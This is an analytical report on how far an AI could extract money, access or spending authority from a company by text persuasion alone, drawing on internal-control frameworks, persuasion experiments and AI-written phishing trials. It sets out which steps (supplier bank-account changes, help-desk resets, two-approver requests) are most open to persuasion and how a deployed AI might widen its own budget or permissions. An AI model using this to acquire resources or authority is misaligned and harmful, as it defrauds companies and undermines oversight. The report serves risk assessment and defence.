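# How far persuasive messaging alone could let an AI acquire a company's money, access and spending authority

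## What counts as persuasion alone, and how companies release money and access

Text-only persuasion means getting a person or a software agent to act through written messages alone, whether the messages are true or false. An AI system that writes well could use it to try to obtain money, computing power, staff time, access to accounts and systems, or spending authority from a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses criminals who use AI-generated content to get people to send money or sensitive information, as well as manipulation as a way for AI systems to evade human oversight. How much a company would hand over depends on the message, who reads it, and the approvals the company requires before releasing a payment. These approval procedures get less attention than the writing, but persuading a clerk who cannot release a payment gains the sender little.

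### Where persuasion ends

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Within persuasion, they distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the reader can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the reader's capacity to reason. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion and nudging as separate from persuasion, because coercion forcibly narrows a person's options and nudging rearranges the choices a person faces.

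In this report, text-only persuasion includes both honest argument and deception, because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence and the company pays the same amount either way. Evidence also suggests that the number of manipulative cues in a message is a poor predictor of what the message will obtain. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The participants were crowd workers discussing public policy, finance or health with a chatbot, so the finding applies only loosely to an employee with an invoice to approve.

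Hacking can be hard to separate from persuasion. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes deceiving someone to obtain unauthorized access or commit fraud. Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to many people, often adds a technical component, and several of the definitions that NIST collects involve a fake website that records what the victim types. A workable distinction is between what a reader chooses to do and what software does without the reader's knowledge. The sender has used persuasion alone if an employee reads a message and then pays an invoice or adds a user to a system, but has broken in if opening an attachment installs a program. A fake login page involves both, because the employee's visit is evidence about persuasion, while anything the sender later takes with the stolen password is gained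 by intrusion.

The definition also excludes cloned voices and video calls. They supply a kind of evidence about identity that text cannot, and when a phone call follows an email, it is hard to know what the email would have achieved by itself. Ransom demands are excluded because they rely on files that someone has already locked or stolen. Selling something openly at a fair price is excluded too. An AI that sells translations at the going rate may acquire money through very persuasive sales letters, but the customer receives something worth the price. A gift, a grant of free computing time, or payment for work that nobody did would count.

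### Who is writing

An impostor is an outsider who poses as someone the company trusts, such as a supplier or an executive. In business email compromise, for example, a message that appears to come from a trusted colleague or supplier leads the company to pay the wrong account. The impostor exploits a relationship in which payments are already routine, but one call to the real person can expose the fraud.

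An open outsider is an AI system that tells the company it is an AI with no connection to it, then asks for what it wants. It has no false identity to expose. But it also has no supplier record, purchase order or manager expecting to hear from it, so it must persuade someone to start a process that would already be half complete for an impostor.

A deployed AI already works inside the company, perhaps as an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, payment or code systems. It can request a larger budget or wider permissions through the usual staff channels without having to establish its identity. The role the company has given it sets its limits. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists authorization risks and excessive agency among the problems with AI agents. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway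 Commission, is a private body funded by five American accounting and auditing associations. It advises companies to name an owner for each AI tool, define by role who or what may post transactions, and separate the people who configure a system from those who review its output. How much a deployed AI could gain through persuasion therefore depends largely on who can widen its limits and whether that takes one person's approval or several.

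### How a company lets go of money and access

Accountants call the procedures that govern all this "internal control." Many companies use the framework that COSO publishes. The equivalent for federal agencies is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), better known as the Green Book, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress. GAO keeps the Green Book consistent with COSO's framework, so the two describe a payment in much the same terms. Both set out what an organization should do, so they aren't evidence that a given company does it.

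Companies start with written limits on who may approve what. Under GAO's standards, only people acting within the scope of their authority may authorize a transaction, and management may require approval from several levels or units where the risk is greater. Kansas State University's *Components of the Internal Control Activity* similarly states that approval authority should match the nature and significance of the transaction. An AI that fully persuades an employee with a $5,000 limit can therefore obtain no more than $5,000 at a time through that employee.

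Segregation of duties means that no single person can request, approve and carry out the same payment or change. Kansas State University, for example, forbids any individual to hold more than one of authorization, custody and record keeping. This is a strong obstacle to a sender who has persuaded only one employee, but GAO acknowledges that two employees may collude to get around it. A sender can achieve the same effect without any dishonesty inside the company by convincing the requester and the approver separately, or by convincing a requester who seems so sure that the approver signs.

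Small companies often lack the staff to separate duties. COSO gives the example of Luther Optical, where two purchasing employees can each prepare, authorize and issue orders of up to $5,000, and nobody reviews them before they go out. The company relies on later checks by a payables clerk, who matches each invoice to an order and a receiving report before payment, and a controller, who reviews purchases priced more than 10 percent above average cost. A sender who persuaded one purchasing employee could get such an order issued without anyone else's consent, but the clerk would still check for a receiving report before payment.

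Companies control access to systems in the same way. Each account carries permissions, such as the right to read a file, edit it or run a program. GAO expects these to match the holder's responsibilities and to change promptly when the holder changes jobs. Frencorp, another of COSO's example companies, uses software that blocks the assignment of incompatible roles to one person. The help desk is probably the weakest point, because it restores access for people who cannot log in and so cannot prove their identity in the usual way. GAO lists in-person checks, remote physical verification and knowledge-based questions as ways to confirm who is asking. Knowledge-based questions offer the least protection against a sender who works only in text, because they require only a written answer.

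### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose that a mill bills Go Rite Sports, a sporting-goods manufacturer in COSO's worked examples, for $40,000 of cloth. (The mill and the amount are invented for illustration.)

Much of the checking happens before the invoice arrives. Someone at Go Rite has approved the mill as a supplier and entered it in the supplier master file, the list of firms the company will buy from. When a purchasing agent draws up the order, software fills in the supplier and the price from approved files. It blocks any order to a supplier not on the list, and the purchasing manager reviews blocked orders daily and has them corrected or cancelled. A price outside the approved range needs the manager's consent. A buyer then checks the order, including whether it exceeds the agent's limit, and signs it.

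A message can change the outcome at any step in this sequence where a person weighs reasons. It might help persuade someone to add a new supplier to the list or accept an odd price. It has much less effect on the automatic steps.

When the invoice arrives, software compares it with the purchase order and with the receiving document, which the warehouse made when the cloth came in. Accountants call this a three-way match. It covers prices, quantities and arithmetic, and if the differences exceed a set threshold, the invoice is blocked until the payables manager has investigated. The wording of the covering email doesn't affect this comparison, but wording may well affect the manager who decides what to do about a blocked invoice, or the department that confirms receipt, particularly when the company has bought a service and there are no goods to count. Companies have also begun to use generative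 AI for the matching, and COSO warns that malicious inputs can hijack such a process, so wording may now have more effect on this step than it used to.

The match shows that Go Rite owes the mill $40,000, but not that the bank account in the supplier record belongs to the mill. If an impostor's message persuades an employee to change that account number, the money goes to the wrong account. The payment still passes every later check because the invoice is genuine, the goods arrived and the amount is correct. The account change is probably the most valuable step in the payment process for an impostor to target. The natural defence is callback verification, in which the employee confirms the change through a separate contact channel already on file.

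Some requests bypass the usual payment procedure, as when someone posing as an executive asks for an urgent transfer with no purchase order. When a real executive asks staff to set the procedure aside, GAO calls it management override and treats it as a fraud risk in its own right. After payment, companies reconcile their records with the bank's and run recovery audits. These checks come too late to stop the money from leaving, but they affect how much of it the requester keeps.

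### What the sender can expect to keep

The steps from message to money combine into a product:

**Expected amount kept = messages sent × share delivered × compliance rate × chance of passing the checks × amount per request × share retained**

Risk analyses often multiply factors in this way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of AI-assisted attack, including phishing and business email compromise by amateurs. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that every step succeeds and the harm from a success. They treat each step as either succeeding or failing, and acknowledge that this simplification leaves out degrees of success. Partial success is common when the target is money, because a bank may recover some of a payment, so the share retained is a separate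 factor here.

*Messages sent* is the number of requests, so ten emails about one payment count as one. Cost hardly limits this number, since researching a target and writing a tailored email costs roughly four cents, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

*Share delivered* is the share of messages that get past filters and reach a reader. In the same experiment, only 60 of 101 participants showed any activity, so some of the others may never have looked at their mail.

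*Compliance rate* is the share of those readers who take the requested action. The *chance of passing the checks* is the probability that the action then gets through approval limits, matching and any callback.

*Amount per request* is the average amount among requests that pass. A continuing spending authority counts as the total the sender can commit before someone withdraws it, so one grant may equal many payments. Access to a system has no monetary value by itself, so it counts only once someone has put a value on what it yields.

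*Share retained* is what remains after recalls, frozen accounts and the cut taken by mule-account holders, who receive stolen money and pass it on.

Nearly all of a deployed AI's messages reach their recipients, so its success depends mostly on the company's checks. An outside AI that is open about what it is may get many of its messages delivered but persuade almost no one to comply.

The factors are correlated, so multiplying their averages can give a badly wrong total. Calculating each type of request separately and adding up the results avoids this error. Suppose one request is for $1,000 and passes the checks half the time, while another is for $1,000,000 and passes once in a thousand times. Their expected yields are $500 and $1,000, an average of $750. Multiplying the average amount by the average chance of passing gives about $125,000, because it ignores that large sums need more approvals.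 Multiplying averages can also understate the total, as it would if the companies whose staff comply most readily also have the weakest checks.

The number of messages also affects the chance of success. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, work this out for a phishing campaign against one organization. Let *c* be the chance that a given message succeeds, *a* the chance that a person or a filter raises an alarm about it, and *N* the number of messages. The chance of at least one success and no alarm is

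[1 − (1 − c)^N] × (1 − a)^N

The left-hand term rises with *N* and the right-hand term falls. With *c* at 3 percent and *a* at about 2.5 percent, the result peaks at 28 percent with 26 messages and drops to about 8 percent with 100. When Lohn and Jackson raise *c* to 30 percent and make human reports rarer, to represent an AI that writes as well as a skilled human phisher, the peak rises to 84 percent at nine messages. A filter that catches a quarter of the messages lowers the peak to 28 percent, at two messages. They chose these inputs for illustration, and they assume that each message is independent and that one alarm exposes the entire campaign. The rise and fall is more useful than the exact figures, because it shows that cheap messages do not allow unlimited attempts against a single company, though they do allow a few attempts against each of a great many companies.

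The formula does not include the click rate, which is the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. In the 2024 phishing experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked on fully automated AI emails, compared with 12 percent for ordinary spam. The link was about a research project, and nobody had to pay an invoice or get a colleague's approval. The 54 percent is therefore at best an upper bound on compliance with a more demanding request, and it does not measure the chance of passing the checks. A factor of 54 percent also cannot double, whereas the chance of passing the checks might be one in ten at one company and one in a thousand at another, a hundredfold difference in the product.

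## How persuasive AI-written text is compared with people

The compliance rate depends partly on how persuasive the message is. Researchers have mostly measured persuasiveness in paid online studies, where a participant chats by text with an AI or a person and then states an opinion, answers a question or decides what to do with a small sum. In the largest comparison with experts, the AI was clearly more persuasive, but a meta-analysis from the end of 2025 found no difference between AI and people. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used short, static messages, many written by models that are now several generations old.

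### AI against trained and well-paid people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuasive effect is how many points higher a group's final ratings were than the control group's.

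Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with ordinary survey workers, who have little reason to try hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered all but one kind prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
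| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament winners came from a four-round contest among 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals everyone argued about. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

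The AI outperformed the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each individual persuader in the first two experiments, no person matched the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group of persuaders.

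### Why length and speed matter

An elite debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by making changes for both the debaters and the AI.

First, forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their messages became 19 percent longer and their conversations contained 54 percent more checkable factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

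The researchers then slowed the AI down to about 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted as many turns as before, so the number of turns does not explain the drop.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains the difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, they found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. Accuracy seems to have mattered less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and how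 much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had.

This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the slowdown changed length and speed as well as the number of claims. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a given reader cares about, or the list might just look like a strong case. The explanation matters for a company because an approver who needs one particular document is unlikely to be persuaded by thirty facts about something else.

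Even without its lead, the AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had just had eight hours of coaching. Those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, while random laypeople moved it by 4.7, so an AI held to human speed would probably still be about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. Email imposes a similar limit. An instant reply makes no difference to a payables clerk who checks mail a few times a day, and the clerk may not read 300 words. An AI's advantage over a skilled human fraudster is therefore probably smaller by email than in live chat, though it may keep its advantage over an unskilled one.

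### Requests for money

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers had told Claude to offer concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

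Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people gave by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The AI's 14.7-point lead over the canvassers is well established, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio of about three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The canvassers had to type every message during the conversation because the researchers had disabled pasting. The experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so it is unknown whether the AI would have kept its lead at human speed.

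*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the number of claims explains the donations. In its experiments, AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across versions of the AI, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was close to zero. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points.

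In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same holds in companies, an AI would get the most from employees who already want to say yes, such as a manager who hopes to buy a certain tool or an officer whose job is to give out free computing time.

Persuading people to spend more is different from persuading them to spend the same money on something else. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search page listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of readers picked one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot actively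 promoted them. The researchers then offered each reader $1 in place of the book. Only 30 to 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the search page and the chatbots. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

The AI had a large effect on which book people took but no detectable effect on whether they valued it above a dollar. This suggests that, in a company, it would be much easier for an AI to steer an order that a department was already going to place than to get the department to place one it had not planned.

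None of these figures is a general rate at which AI extracts money. Akbulut and colleagues, who also let participants commit money, found that results differed between topics and countries. The sums in all of these experiments were also tiny, and the researchers had usually given participants the money a few minutes earlier.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

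About four and a half months after the original conversation, the participants received a new £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

This decay in persuasion matters little for a single payment. Once the money has left, the employee no longer needs to stay convinced, though an employee with second thoughts may report the payment while the bank can still recall it. The decay matters more for continuing spending authority, because someone will review it at the next budget round or when the manager who granted it moves on. An AI that got the authority through one persuasive conversation would probably have to make its case again.

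A deployed AI may talk to the same manager every day. It is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain, strengthen or weaken the persuasive effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions future research should test.

### Why the meta-analysis found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons between AI and people. Some of these studies had measured opinions on a five-point scale and others the share of people who complied, so the results needed a common unit. Hölbling and colleagues used a standard one, Hedges' *g*:

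**g = (average result with AI − average result with people) ÷ standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size**

Hölbling and colleagues compared AI with people using *g*, the difference in average persuasion divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of results among people in the same group. A *g* of zero means that AI and people did equally well. The overall *g* was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who dealt with an AI was more persuaded than about 51 percent of those who dealt with a human.

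*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a quiz experiment. The researchers paid human persuaders to steer quiz takers towards assigned answers, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time. Individual rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the 7.6-point gap is a *g* of about 0.38. The average person in the AI group complied more often than about 65 percent of the people who faced human persuaders.

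An earlier version of this experiment is one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis, so the average of 0.02 covers results that differ a good deal. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). The near-zero average is therefore compatible with AI being clearly more persuasive than people in some settings and clearly less persuasive in others.

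The age of the models may be one reason for the disagreement with later work. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between model families when they tested model family alone, but each family had only three to five comparisons, so the test could have missed a substantial difference.

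Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that newer models are more persuasive. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and political campaign advertisements. In the 2026 paper, conversations with models from 2025 raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a video advertisement. However, the video lasted less than a minute, and a human in the same chat might have done better than it did. Older models can also be more persuasive than people, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was when compared with paid people in the quiz.

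Dialogue probably explains more of the variation in results. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single static message. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed AI model, format and topic together, the estimate for static messages was 0.49 lower (in *g*) than for conversations, a very large gap. But they warn that the analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimated six numbers from 12 results and also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4.

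The slowdown experiment is stronger evidence that format affects persuasiveness, because Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately changed the AI's output and compared it with the same AI at full speed. The static messages in the meta-analysis all had fewer than 500 words, whereas an AI that writes 294 words per reply passes that length in its second message. Short static texts remove the AI's advantage in volume much as the slowdown did, and in both cases the AI was about as persuasive as people.

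Differences in study design also explain some of the disagreement. The outcomes in the meta-analysis ranged from compliance to participants' opinions of how effective a message seemed, which are a poor guide to what they would do. Hackenburg and colleagues used much stronger human opponents than most earlier researchers, but this should have made the AI's lead smaller, so it does not help explain the disagreement.

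The best estimate is that a current model is more persuasive than almost anyone in a live conversation. The evidence on single short messages is older and suggests that AI and people are about equally persuasive.

### Finding out what the target wants

The success of a request to a company often depends on information the sender initially lacks, such as what an approver already knows or which objection is holding up a decision. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built around this problem. A persuader reveals facts about three policy proposals to get a target to choose the one the persuader prefers. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two particular ones leads it to choose the persuader's preferred proposal, but learning all four leads it to choose a different one. Revealing everything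 therefore fails, so the persuader needs to work out what the target knows and values.

Moore and colleagues tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first experiment, o3 tried to persuade a simple program that answered questions honestly and changed its choice only when new facts justified it. The model did very well when it could see the program's knowledge and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to ask for them. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when o3 could see the targets' knowledge and preferences. Moore and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the program, respond to rhetoric.

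Companies contain both kinds of target. A strict approver with a checklist is more like the program, and good writing won't win their approval if the sender hasn't found out what is on the checklist. A colleague asked for a favour is more like the human targets. But o3 is an old model, and current models may not have its trouble asking the right questions.

Persuasion tests that use no human participants need particular care because they can rank the same models very differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In one, the model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from a simulated person. In others, it argues for a debatable opinion or encourages someone to eat less meat. If the tests measured a single ability, they would rank the models in a similar order,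 but the average rank correlation among the eight most reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Part of the reason is that some models refuse some tasks. Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as zero persuasion, and found that uneven refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. A model may therefore score low on the con-artist test because it is unwilling to deceive, in which case the score is little evidence of what it could obtain if it were willing. The type of task also seems to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other. A high score for arguing for a policy is therefore weak evidence that a model could talk someone out of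 money.

### Trust built over several days

Conversations of ten or fifteen minutes leave little time for a relationship to form. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment, part of a study of romance scams, in which criminals befriend people by text before steering them to fake investments. For seven days, 22 participants texted with two partners they believed were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants complied with 46 percent of the AI's requests and 18 percent of the human partners' requests.

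Participants also reported more trust in the AI, and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. The compliance figures are uncertain because, with only 22 participants, the gap amounts to about six decisions. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the people recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may just have found one app more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a professional scammer may have months of practice. Participants had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which removed the hard first step of getting a stranger to reply.

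Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and all of them described senior human specialists taking over for the final request. Criminals who already used AI for translating and drafting did not trust it to make that request. Still, a 46 percent compliance rate after a week of friendly messages suggests that an AI may gain more from patience than from a well-written first request, because it can keep up many such conversations at little cost.

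Learning from experience which advisers to ignore might protect people from bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability that participants first answered alone and then discussed with an adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without the correct answers, participants could not tell the two AIs apart, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the accurate one. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, participants relied more on the AI (83 percent, compared with 65 percent for humans).

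Liu and colleagues found that an AI can lose this trust quickly when people catch it arguing for a wrong answer. After quiz takers caught Claude doing this, their compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent, whereas compliance with human persuaders barely fell after they were caught. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question.

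Employees often work without timely feedback. If a clerk changes a supplier's bank details because of a false message, nothing looks wrong until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. Until then, the clerk is like the participants who never saw the correct answers, and may well approve a second request from the same sender.

The quiz also shows why a raw compliance rate can overstate the effect of persuasion. Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 percent of the time when a human did. But quiz takers working alone got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. Claude's deception reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and human deception reduced it by about 8. Similarly, some employees at a company would approve almost any plausible invoice, however it was written.

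### From paid participants to employees

The comparison with people is the safest finding to apply to a company, and the percentages themselves apply much less well. If AI writes at least as persuasively as skilled humans, then what human fraudsters obtain by text is a reasonable starting point for estimating what an AI could obtain with the same request.

One reason is that the participants were paid to stay in the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and an employee can delete a message after the first line. Phishing trials at real workplaces reflect this better, although most of them record clicks rather than payments. A deployed AI would have less trouble getting attention, because its colleagues have to read its messages to do their jobs.

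Another difference is that participants owned the £1 bonus and could give it away without anyone's permission, while an employee would be spending the company's money. An employee may be easier to persuade because they lose nothing personally, but harder because they may have to explain the payment to a manager or an auditor. These experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

The participants also had no rules to follow. An employee can politely refuse a request by citing an approval limit. But a sender can also learn from the rules what an acceptable request looks like. An employee who would question an odd favour may approve a request that has the right form and reference number without thinking about whether it makes sense.

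Perhaps the largest difference is that the participants decided alone. The quiz rules even banned them from searching the web. An employee can ask a colleague whether a request looks right, and many payments require a second person's approval. As a rough calculation, suppose a request needs two employees to agree, the sender has to persuade each of them separately, and the compliance rates are those from the week-long experiment, 46 percent for the AI and 18 percent for the human. (Rates for real payments would presumably be much lower.) The AI then succeeds about 21 percent of the time and the human about 3 percent. The second approval cuts the AI's success rate by more than half, but raises it from about two and a half times the human's rate to more than six times.

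That calculation is right only if the two employees decide independently, which they don't if they talk to each other. The success rate may stay close to 46 percent if the first employee vouches for the request, but it may fall to almost zero if the first employee mentions doubts.

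## How often employees act on AI-written phishing messages

Many employers send harmless phishing messages to their own staff as a security exercise, and researchers have used these exercises to test AI-written messages. In one large trial, about 10% of employees clicked the link in an AI-personalized email. In another, about 5% of recipients entered data on the linked page. None of the messages in these trials asked for payment.

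### A trial at a German university

Spear phishing means sending deceptive messages, each tailored to one recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested it during regular security training for 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. The public web held some information about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, software searched for the person's email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. A person read every email before it went out.

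A senior security researcher wrote another 100 personalized emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. Everyone else got either a generic password-reset notice, much like those in the university's earlier training, or a generic survey invitation that GPT-4o wrote.

| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
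| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's headline rates are 10.0, 24.2, 3.7 and 4.1 percent. The 10.0 percent rate, for AI personalization, is a share of messages sent, while the others are shares of messages delivered. Measured as a share of messages delivered, the AI personalization rate is 10.4 percent.

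Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization raises the click rate 2.74-fold. That figure is probably too high, partly because it includes the 100 hand-written emails. Also, everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, but 3,731 of the 4,331 people who got a generic one had none. Among employees with public information, the generic emails drew 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9 percent, and AI-personalized emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often. That difference is too large to be chance, but the difference from the AI-written generic email alone (18 clicks from 264 deliveries) might be chance.

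The hand-written emails were clicked more than twice as often as the AI's. Only 99 were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the AI emails' 10.4 percent. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. The most likely reason is that Czybik and colleagues used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which ran on a single graphics card. They chose these models to protect employees' data and to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services.

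Having more information about a person did not make the AI's phishing emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7 percent for employees with the shortest profiles, 12.1 percent for the middle group and 6.3 percent for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and lost the details that make a message feel personal. The evidence for this is weak, because the median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 17 percent for the longest profiles and 18 percent for the others. People with a large public presence may instead get more unsolicited mail and trust it less.

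The trial's 10 percent is an underestimate of what a determined sender would get. A week before the first emails, the university told all staff that an exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. Better models would also have helped, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did in a small side test with consenting volunteers.

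Other features of the study pushed the 10 percent figure up. The university put the sending server on its spam filter's list of approved senders, so the filter blocked none of the emails. University staff also get plenty of genuine mail from strangers about conferences and collaborations, which most of the AI's emails imitated. A payables clerk at a manufacturer probably gets less mail of that kind. For clicks alone, though, the weaker models and the warning probably lowered the figure more than these features raised it, and a current model would likely exceed 10 percent at the same university.

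### Why a smaller trial found 54 percent

The journal article *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment on 101 people, divided into four groups. Fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each had a 54 percent click rate, compared with 56 percent for AI emails that a person could correct and 12 percent for ordinary spam. The AI emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 70 percent.

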